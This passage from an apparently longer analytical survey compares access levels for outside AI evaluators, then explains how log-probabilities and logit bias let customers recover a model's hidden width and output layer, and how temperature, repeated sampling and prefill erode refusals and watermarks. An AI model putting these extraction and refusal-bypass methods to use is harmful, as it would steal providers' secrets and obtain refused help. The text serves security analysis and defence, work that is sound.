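The access researchers needed varied a lot by field. Most evaluations of capabilities and safety needed only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model produces its behaviour, often had to inspect and modify its internals. Bucknall and Trager also found that researchers who lacked information about a model's design or training could report that it had some ability, but often couldn't say why.

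They recommended dedicated research interfaces that give each project only the access it needs. Their taxonomy mostly lists types of access rather than ranking them, and it doesn't place fine-tuning above seeing output probabilities.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) returns to the colour-based names and adds two terms. *De facto white-box* access lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, for example through an interface, but not copy its parameters. *Outside-the-box* access covers everything around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

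| What the auditor can do | Black | Gray | De facto white | White | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use sampling probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use gradients or activations, or fine-tune | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy the parameters | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Examine code, data and methods | No | No | No | No | Yes |

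De facto white-box access lets an auditor run the computations that a copy of the weights would allow, while the weights stay with the provider.

The last column can't be ranked against the other four, because each side permits things that the other doesn't. An auditor with only outside-the-box access is much like the document holder from the first section, except that the company has agreed to the auditor's access.

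A customer who uses an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't clearly fit any of the access levels. Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only at levels that also include access to gradients and activations, which such a service doesn't offer.

### Three levels for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed set of levels. It covers outside evaluators who test, usually before a model's release, whether the model could help with something like a cyberattack. It first separates access to the model, information about it, and time. The first two resemble capability and knowledge, and time is part of the budget.

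They then put the pieces back together as three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, switching classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on custom data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to classifiers |
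| Training data | Excluded sources, topics with both harmless and dangerous uses, areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
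| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

A *helpful-only* model is one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. A *custom loss* lets the evaluator decide what training rewards and penalises.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or cases where the decision to release depends on the results. They think companies could provide AL2 now. They know of no case in which an outside evaluator has had white-box access to a closed model.

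The short names are less exact than the table. AL1 is described as giving "minimal" information, but it includes details of the safety filters that Charnock and colleagues class elsewhere as substantial disclosure. AL2 is described as giving substantial information, but it adds nothing about training data, because no leading company appears to have disclosed more about it than AL1 requires.

Companies can also set the depth of model access and the disclosure of each kind of information separately. Three depths of access and three levels of disclosure for each of four kinds of information give 3 × 3⁴ = 243 combinations, even before counting time. AL1 to AL3 name only three combinations, and a company that offers a different one still has to describe it.

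### Matching the levels to the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to fill a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission's status page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was still voluntary in September 2026. The page listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

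The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its stated objectives (reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition; Zacherl, 2025). Enforcement of the underlying rules starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

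The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate access to the model", including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safety measures. Independent outside evaluators must get the same access. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and signatories must tell the EU's AI Office what access they provided.

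The Code doesn't rank these kinds of access. It mentions activations and the least restricted version of the model in the same sentence, whereas Charnock and colleagues put activations in AL3 and the least restricted version in AL1.

They base their ranking on the Code's glossary, which defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to the more innovative option.

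This is a reasonable way to make a vague word concrete, but the glossary lists three ways to do what is suitable and doesn't make any one of them sufficient. Charnock and colleagues accept that following best practice, or even the state of the art, won't necessarily satisfy the Code. The match will also change over time, because best practice depends on what companies accept. Even in 2026 the match was loose, since they report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of AL1's 20 business days.

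AL1 might also fall short of the Code's requirement that evaluators draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Suppose a company lets its customers fine-tune a model but gives its evaluators only AL1. The evaluators have the helpful-only version, which the customers lack, but they can't check what further training might add. A reassuring result from the evaluators therefore doesn't cover what customers could do by fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues cite a recommendation from the AI Evaluator Forum that would fix this by giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users have it.

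### Why a short vocabulary is worth having

Still, there is a good case for named levels. A company can promise AL2 for every major release, and outsiders can tell whether it kept the promise. A regulator can require AL2 above some risk threshold. It's hard to imagine either doing this with a Hasse diagram, or with a list of oracles that differs for every provider.

Readers of a safety report also need to know what access the evaluators had. If two teams both report that they found no dangerous capability, one after a week of sending prompts and the other after a month of fine-tuning, the second result is much stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. With named levels, a report can state this on its first page. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares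 the Code's access provisions with the external testing of eight AI companies, and common terms would make such comparisons easier.

Shared terms may also save time. Charnock and colleagues expect companies and evaluators to negotiate less if they can follow a standard. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) likewise recommend common language and access tiers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British think tank RUSI.

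The strongest argument for bundling is that access, information and time are often useful only in combination. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about malware, an evaluator who can only send prompts may not know whether the model lacks the ability or is following a system prompt that restricts its answers. Reading the system prompt helps settle this. Information alone isn't enough either. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find by sending prompts, even for someone with the full training dataset, and easier for someone who can inspect the model's internals. Hundreds of pages of internal reports are also of little use to evaluators who have only a week to read them.

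It can make sense to describe an attacker's knowledge and access separately, since an attacker has whatever mixture of the two they managed to get. A company writing an auditor's contract can choose a mixture that works, so it can make sense to combine them there.

### Misuse and copying

Charnock and colleagues class both a helpful-only model and the ability to turn off safety classifiers as black-box access (AL1), and log-probabilities as gray-box access (AL2). If these levels also measured danger, giving a dishonest evaluator log-probabilities would be more dangerous than giving them a helpful-only model or letting them turn off the classifiers.

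For misuse, the reverse is true. An evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack can ask the helpful-only model, a risk that Charnock and colleagues mention. Turning off the classifiers removes another barrier. Log-probabilities from the ordinary model don't provide forbidden answers. They can help an attacker search for a jailbreak, but an attacker who has a model that doesn't refuse has little need for a jailbreak.

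Log-probabilities are probably more useful than the helpful-only version to an attacker who wants to copy the model. They reveal more about the model per answer than text does, and can expose details of its architecture. The helpful-only version is of some use, because the attacker could train a surrogate on its answers to questions that the public version refuses, but it doesn't reveal much about the model's design.

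The gray-box label therefore fits the risk of copying fairly well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes auditor access similarly, with stronger access bringing the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The risk of misuse follows a different order and may increase most at AL1, the lowest level.

Companies' past behaviour doesn't follow the labels either. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reported that many developers sold access to fine-tuning, while researchers often couldn't get base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning as gray-box access and sampling from an earlier checkpoint, such as a base model, as black-box access. Companies may have considered base models riskier, or may have expected them to make no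 money.

One could reply that the levels are meant to describe how deeply someone can evaluate a model, not to measure danger. If so, there is good reason to rank log-probabilities higher. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a particular dangerous option once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 10,000 answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing that option, but needs only one query if the interface reports the option's probability.

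I find this reply mostly convincing, although which access counts as deeper depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A helpful-only version is probably more useful than log-probabilities for finding out what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. The colours describe how much of the model's internal workings an evaluator can see, which is related to depth but not the same.

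Charnock and colleagues write that black-box access maintains "strong security guarantees", that gray-box access carries more significant security risks and that white-box access carries the most. This ranking makes sense if security means protecting the company's designs and weights. But a reader who thinks it also means protecting the public could conclude that AL1 is safe to offer widely, even though AL1 includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

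For the same reason, the levels would be easy to misapply in a threat model. An attacker with AL1 access isn't weak. The fine-tuning customer has part of what AL2 adds but lacks the helpful-only model and the documents that come with AL1, so none of the three levels describes them.

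## What token probabilities and logit bias give away

Most of these schemes place log-probabilities somewhere between plain text and the weights. In the white-to-black scale, this placement is based on the assumption that customers learn about a model's answers, while facts about its internals stay with insiders. In March 2024, two groups of researchers showed that this assumption was wrong for several of OpenAI's models. They worked out a design detail that OpenAI hadn't published, using only log-probabilities and logit bias, which were available to any paying customer. One group also copied the last layer of two models for less than $20.

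### Counting dimensions

The design detail was the model's *width*, the number of entries in its final hidden state. Call the width d, the hidden state h and the output matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are

z = W h

The prompt changes h but not W. In the smallest version of LLaMA, an open-weight model, d is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits. The lists of logits all lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however many prompts a customer sends.

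A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows how a customer can use this.

| Token | Row of W | Logit when h = (3, 1) | Logit when h = (1, 2) | Logit when h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| E | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The customer sees only the three lists of logits. The second list isn't a multiple of the first, so the model's width must be at least 2. But the third list is twice the first minus the second, and every later list will also be some combination of the first two. The customer can conclude that the width is 2 without seeing W or h. If the width had been 3, the third list would almost certainly have been independent of the first two.

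The customer can also recover most of W from the lists. Placed side by side, the first two lists form a five-by-two matrix that equals W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix G. No number of queries can determine G, because a provider could double W and halve every hidden state without changing any logit. The customer can also see that C is always A + B, D is always 2A − B and E is always A − B, so for a new prompt they only need to measure A and B.

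With real models, rounding errors keep the lists from being exact combinations of each other. Researchers therefore use *singular values*, which measure how far a set of lists extends in each direction. About d of them are large and the rest are close to zero. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) on six open models of known width, and their estimates were within one of the true width for five. They got 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, because the model's hidden states extended in only 757 directions at the precision they used.

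OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities instead of logits, but this made little difference. For any one prompt, the log-probabilities equal the logits minus a constant. Subtracting each list's average removes the constant, so the counting works as before.

### Why logit bias mattered

A bigger obstacle was that the interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, out of about 100,000. Customers could use logit bias to choose which tokens appeared in the top five.

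In the earlier example, a model gives "Sorry" a logit of 2, "That" 1 and "Sure" 0. If the interface shows only the top two tokens, a customer sees "Sorry" and "That" but not "Sure". The customer then adds a bias of 3 to "Sure" and asks again, and the interface returns log probabilities of −0.41 for "Sure" and −1.41 for "Sorry". "Sure" is ahead by 1 with a bias of 3, so its original logit must be 2 below that of "Sorry". The customer can recover the gaps between all the logits by repeating this for each token.

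When the interface shows five tokens, the customer can use one as a reference and learn the relative logits of four others with each query. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the model's width d takes fewer queries per prompt, because the customer needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens.

A reviewer who considered the two options separately could easily have approved both, because five token probabilities out of 100,000 seem to reveal very little and logit bias looks like a way to steer text. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) wrote that they knew of no way to recover the full list of probabilities from an interface without logit bias.

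Logit bias is useful to an attacker even without log-probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already described how to raise a token's bias until the model picks it. "Sure" starts to win when its bias passes 2, which again gives the gap. Carlini and colleagues made this faster by searching for many tokens at once, and compared several kinds of interface:

| What the customer sees | Permitted bias | Queries per logit | Accuracy |
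|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Any within a wide range | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Top log-probability | −1 or 0 | 1 | 6.1 bits |
| Chosen token only | Any within a wide range | 3.7 | 18 bits |

In the second row, customers can't push a token to the top, so they have to infer its probability from its effect on another token. Lowering the logit of "Sure" by 1 raises the probability of "Sorry" from 66.5% to 70.5%. If P is the top token's old probability and P′ its new one, the probability of the lowered token was

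p = (1 − P / P′) / (1 − 1/e)

which gives 9.0% for "Sure", even though "Sure" never appeared in the output. Carlini and colleagues thought these limits were much tighter than any provider would impose in practice.

### What the two groups recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were on sale on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
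|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers copied the last layer of ada and babbage, but not of the other three models, to protect their weights. After allowing for the unknown matrix G, the typical error in a copied weight was less than 0.001. They could also tell which of two common normalisation methods ada and babbage used, because only one of the methods removes a dimension.

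Finlayson and colleagues studied a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested a width in that range. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could only have made the count too high. From that width, they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time.

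The upper limit of about 4,650 is fairly reliable, but the guesses that follow are weaker. Assuming that the width is a power of two would have given the wrong answer for babbage-002, whose width turned out to be 1,536.

Neither group recovered anything before the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further because the rest of the network isn't linear, although other researchers have completely extracted much smaller networks. Carlini and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a transformer's output matrix exactly from its logits, because of matrices like G.

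Carlini and colleagues treated this as an attack and proposed defences, but Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm, because customers could use the same method to check on a provider. The space that a model's logits occupy works as a signature. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has changed the last layer.

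### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable before they published, and deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models. OpenAI then stopped logit bias from affecting the top log-probabilities, so customers could no longer use a bias to bring a token into the top five and read its value. Google also changed its interface. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that had let them see log-probabilities for the prompt.

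The change made the attack more expensive without preventing it. By the figures above, a customer who sees only the chosen token needs about 15 times as many queries per logit. (An attacker may also find a substitute for log-probabilities in the training loss that a fine-tuning service reports.)

Removing logit bias would stop these attacks, but honest customers use it to ban words or control the format of an answer. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses learned biases to adapt a model whose weights the customer can't change. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would block their attack and keep some of these uses. They also showed that a provider could disguise a model's width by adding fake dimensions filled with noise, and they made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide.

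These results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI announced shutdown dates of September 28, 2026, for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and October 23 for the version that Finlayson and colleagues studied. But in October 2026, OpenAI's reference page for chat completions still listed the log-probability and logit bias options, though not every model supports them. The page says that the system adds the bias before sampling, but not whether the returned log-probabilities include it, so customers can't tell from the documentation whether the 2024 fix is still in place.

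Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also lists both options, but one of its pages from August 2025 rules them out for reasoning models.

Developers' own tests gave less consistent results. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported getting log-probabilities for five tokens per position from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a value for the chosen token but produced a server error when the developer asked for two or more. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but refused log-probabilities. That resembles another defence Carlini and colleagues proposed, which was to let customers use either option but not both in one query.

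Google's interfaces also differ from one another. Google Cloud's reference lists log-probabilities, but Google's newer Interactions interface omits them. A developer who asked about this on Google's forum (LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*) was told it was "working as intended". Another developer reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that seemingly every Gemini model they tried through a third route failed to return log-probabilities. Weights & Biases, which hosts models for other developers, lists both log-probabilities and logit bias in its request format.

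### Leaks through rounding

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding can reveal the absolute level of the logits even when a provider returns only text. In exact arithmetic, that level would affect nothing a customer can see.

Computers often store logits as 32-bit numbers, and the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is twice as wide just above 32 as just below. Suppose a customer chooses biases that bring two tokens' scores close to 32, with the second ahead by a tiny margin. If both scores land just below 32, the margin survives and the second token wins. If they land at or above 32, the computer rounds the margin away and the scores tie, which may let the first token win. The customer can then tell from the winner which side of 32 the scores were on, and can find the logits' exact level by repeating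 this with different biases.

The method needs at most 52 queries to recover a pair of logits. It worked on all 128 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, in each of three programs that developers use to run models. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong used only the tokens that an even smaller model output to recover its whole last layer, again up to an unknown matrix.

It's less clear that this would work on a large commercial service. The main result requires that the same prompt produce exactly the same logits every time and that the customer know roughly what range they fall in. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface could give slightly different outputs for identical queries, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

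### How much one layer is worth

The output layer is a small part of a model. LLaMA's output matrix has about 131 million entries in the 7-billion-parameter version, which is just under 2% of the total, and its share falls to about 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they copied. Someone who has only that layer can't run the model or compute gradients through it, so supporters of the white-to-black scale can fairly say that the customer is still far from the white end.

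The order of the scale also holds, since anyone with all the weights can read off the width. But the labels describe what an attacker knows, and that changed during the attack, so "black-box" was accurate only at the start. A customer of ada who began with no inside knowledge could learn one detail of the architecture for $1 and part of the parameters for another $4, which is enough to count as gray-box under NIST's definitions.

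How much this matters depends on what the provider wants to keep secret. It does very little harm to a company worried about someone stealing a working copy of its model. But OpenAI, which had declined to publish the size or architecture of GPT-4, evidently considered the widths of its gpt-3.5 models worth protecting.

Log-probabilities can also leak secrets that aren't in the weights. *Language Model Inversion* uses a model's output probabilities to reconstruct prompts that the attacker can't see, such as a provider's hidden instructions. A customer who can see these probabilities is therefore better placed to recover hidden instructions than a thief who has only the weights. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers given a model's top 20 logits did better than chance at predicting attributes the user hadn't asked about.

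### What a bound would have to cover

As with jailbreaks, providers can't show that an interface is safe by running attacks against it. They would need an upper bound on what a customer can learn from each combination of options.

Carlini and colleagues tried to calculate the fewest queries that any attacker would need to recover the logits when the interface returns only the chosen token. For a vocabulary of 100,000, biases on up to 300 tokens at a time and an error of at most one millionth, their formula gives about 320,000 queries per prompt. But the formula assumes that the logits are independent, and they aren't. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who has already mapped the space that a model's logits occupy can measure some of them and calculate the rest, as in the toy model. If the model has a width of 4,096, the attacker needs to measure 4,096 tokens by trial and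 error, with about 27 queries each. The total is about 110,000 queries, a third of the supposed minimum.

Counting bits gives a limit that doesn't depend on this assumption. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits of information. If each entry in the output matrix of the smallest LLaMA model takes 16 bits, reading out the whole matrix one token at a time would take about 140 million queries. This limit rules out copying large layers with few queries, but it doesn't protect small secrets such as the model's width. A width below 10,000 takes fewer than 14 bits to write down, so in principle a single token could reveal it.

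A useful bound would therefore have to specify the secret, the options and the budget. For example, it might show that a customer who sees only the chosen token, and can send 10,000 queries with logit bias, can't distinguish a width of 4,096 from one of 8,192. Chen and Gong give such a guarantee for the absolute level of the logits. If the provider subtracts the largest logit from every logit before adding the customer's biases, two lists that differ only in level can become identical, and then no later query can tell them apart. But the subtraction doesn't hide the gaps between logits, and a customer can work out the width from those alone.

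## What control over sampling adds

Log-probabilities and logit bias are useful to an attacker mainly because they reveal facts about a model. Other options reveal very little about the weights but still change what the model writes. A customer who raises the temperature, asks the same question a hundred times or writes the first words of the answer may get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

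### Temperature and repetition

Suppose a model facing a dubious request can begin its reply in only two ways, with "Sorry" (logit 5) or "Sure" (logit 0). At temperature T, the odds in favour of "Sorry" are e^(5/T):1, so raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts them from about 148:1 to about 12:1.

| Temperature | "Sure" in one draw | At least once in 10 draws | At least once in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
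| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 55% | 99.96% |

The last two columns use the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per draw and n is the number of independent draws. The same formula gave the earlier figure of about 63% for 100 jailbreak attempts with a 1% chance each. "Sorry" is still the more likely opening at every temperature, but the attacker only needs "Sure" to come up once.

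Top-p and *top-k* both remove unlikely tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, so a top-k of 1 leaves only "Sorry". The effect of top-p depends on the temperature. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99. In the example at T = 1, "Sorry" has 99.3% of the probability, so "Sure" stays in the draw under the old default and drops out under the new one. At T = 2, "Sure" stays in under both defaults if the system applies the temperature before top-p.

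Developers have legitimate reasons to want a high temperature, such as more varied stories or several different attempts at a hard problem. High temperatures used to produce incoherent text because they also make thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer ways of cutting off those tokens keep the text readable. The text also stays readable when the model answers something it would otherwise have refused.

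### Choosing the opening or the format

Prefill effectively gives the customer's chosen opening a probability of 1, so a customer who supplies "Sure" doesn't have to resample until the model produces it. The model still generates every later token in the usual way, and it can still decline after that opening.

Prefill helps an attacker more when a refusal depends mostly on its first few words. Howard and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, are consistent with this, since 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". But Howard and colleagues could also predict whether a model would refuse from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. A model might therefore still refuse after a prefilled opening,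 although they didn't test this.

To force an output format, the provider's software can rule out every token that would break the format at a given position and share the probability among the rest. In the first section's three-token example, a format that excludes "Sorry" raises the probability of "Sure" from 9.0% to 26.9%. The effect resembles a very large negative logit bias, except that the list of banned tokens changes from one position to the next.

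Anthropic introduced a feature of this kind, called structured outputs, in November 2025. It guarantees that an answer fits a *schema*, such as a fixed set of named fields. A schema may leave no obvious place for a refusal, but the model can still refuse in any field that accepts free text. The provider can also run classifiers that don't depend on the format.

### Do newer models still give way?

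In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues varied decoding settings such as temperature on safety-trained open models. According to Howard and colleagues' summary, this alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. The attack didn't require a cleverly worded prompt or any change to the weights.

Later work on *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, found a similar effect. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two small models after extra safety training. On one set of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded much more often once the temperature passed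 0.8. *SafeChain* found that changing top-p and top-k had no significant effect, while the later paper found a mild one.

In a recent test, Howard and colleagues gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. They first recorded which prompts each model refused when it always picked the most likely token, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

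At a temperature of 2, the models kept 91.9% of their refusals on average. The lowest result was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B, the newest Qwen model in the test, on a set of jailbreak prompts. In ten tries per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of not being refused on each new try, the formula above would give 57% for ten tries. The real figures are lower, probably because the non-refusals cluster on certain prompts and because some of them were garbled text. An attacker who repeats a request therefore can't count on the odds in the toy example, because some requests may fail every time while others succeed quickly.

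Replacing a refusal with an answer isn't always harmful, because about half of the prompts were ones a model should answer, and models sometimes refuse those too. When a model had already given a harmless answer, sampling at a temperature of 2 produced a harmful one only 0.7% to 1.4% of the time.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) offers a partial counterexample. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds each, and had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 attempts. Higher temperatures made the verdicts less consistent, but the rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that some answers may have become too incoherent to be useful.

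Larsen's figures on repetition are less alarming than they sound. In 87% of the 3,504 pairings of a model with a request, all 20 attempts failed. In the other 454 pairings, the model fully complied at least once, and an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a compliant answer. Including only pairings with at least one success in 20 attempts rules out high estimates. Many of the unstable requests also concerned copyright, where the right response may be unclear. In a closer look at one model, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

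All of these results come from open models, mostly small ones. They show that the weakness has persisted into 2026 but don't measure it in the largest closed models, some of which no longer accept the settings.

### What providers have withdrawn

Anthropic removed most of these options from its new models during 2026.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
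| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 | No temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | The same limit on sampling settings |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Customers can't force the model to use a tool |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings and prefill can each return an error |

The entries announcing these removals don't give a reason. In its migration guide, Anthropic tells developers to steer the model through the prompt instead of the sampling settings, and to replace prefill with structured outputs or system instructions. It adds that a temperature of 0, which was commonly used to get identical outputs, never guaranteed them. AWS's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.7*, repeats the advice and also gives no reason. When Anthropic changed its default top-p in 2025, by contrast, it said it wanted better answers and fewer tool errors.

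Providers may have removed these options for safety, quality, simpler engineering, or some combination of these. The effect on an attacker is the same whatever the motive, but a provider that removed an option for convenience could restore it for the same reason.

OpenAI is harder to summarise because, as the first section mentioned, the settings it supports vary by model.

An attacker can still sample repeatedly after a provider removes the temperature setting. In the toy example, an attacker needs about 149 draws on average to get "Sure" at a temperature of 1 and about 13 at a temperature of 2, so removing the setting multiplies the average number of draws by about 11. A provider that wants to go further has to limit or monitor repeated requests.

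A provider could also protect refusals while keeping the temperature setting. Howard and colleagues propose that the system first write a few tokens without randomness. If these tokens look like the start of a refusal, the system finishes that answer and returns it. Otherwise it discards them and samples at the temperature the customer chose. This raised the share of refusals kept at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and typically added 2% to 4% to the time a model took to answer other requests. It offers no protection when the model would have complied even without randomness, and Howard and colleagues didn't test it against prefill.

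### A watermark that depends on the settings

Sampling settings can affect watermarks as well as refusals. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had extended its text watermark to three more existing models. It warned that text from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might lack the watermark if the request used a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now gives a similar warning for six models, all released before Claude Opus 4.7. The warning doesn't apply to Opus 4.7 and its successors, which reject those settings.

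Like the codeword watermarks described earlier, Claude's text watermark replaces the random numbers behind the model's choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the replacements come from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act.

This explains why some settings would weaken the watermark. With a top-k of 1, only one token is available, so the key can't affect which token is picked. But the warning covers every non-default value, including higher temperatures, which should leave more choices open. There may be another technical reason that Anthropic hasn't published. Anthropic also hasn't linked the watermark to the removal of the settings.

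The loophole probably helps a determined attacker little, since they can also remove the watermark by rewriting the text completely. But it saves them that work and requires no knowledge of the key, the method or even the watermark's existence. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a chatbot less erratic might therefore remove the watermark by accident. A formal watermark game that fixed the sampling settings would not cover this kind of removal.

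### Why knowledge can't rank these attackers

Suppose two people use the same closed model and know equally little about it. One uses an app whose developer has fixed the settings, and the other has an account that allows prefill and any temperature. The second person can do everything the first can and more. A scale based on knowledge would still rank them equally, because the difference between them doesn't depend on what they know about the architecture.

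The white-to-black scale doesn't separate black-box attackers by how much control they have over sampling, even though nearly all attackers of a closed model are black-box attackers. The scale is still consistent, because sampling settings can be treated as part of the input, which the black-box label already covers. Someone with the weights can also choose any temperature or opening, and so can still simulate black-box access.

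Sampling control is easier to add to the other approaches. A framework with a separate axis for capability can list the sampling settings there, if it defines capability broadly enough. A partial order needs a few more coordinates. In a security game, the temperature, the opening and the format become arguments of the query oracle, and the number of draws becomes its budget.

Without those details, two evaluators could both report testing against a "black-box attacker" and reach opposite conclusions. An evaluator who sampled the toy model once at a temperature of 0 would get "Sorry", while one who sampled it 100 times at a temperature of 2 would almost certainly get "Sure" at least once.

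## How much power a fine-tuning endpoint gives

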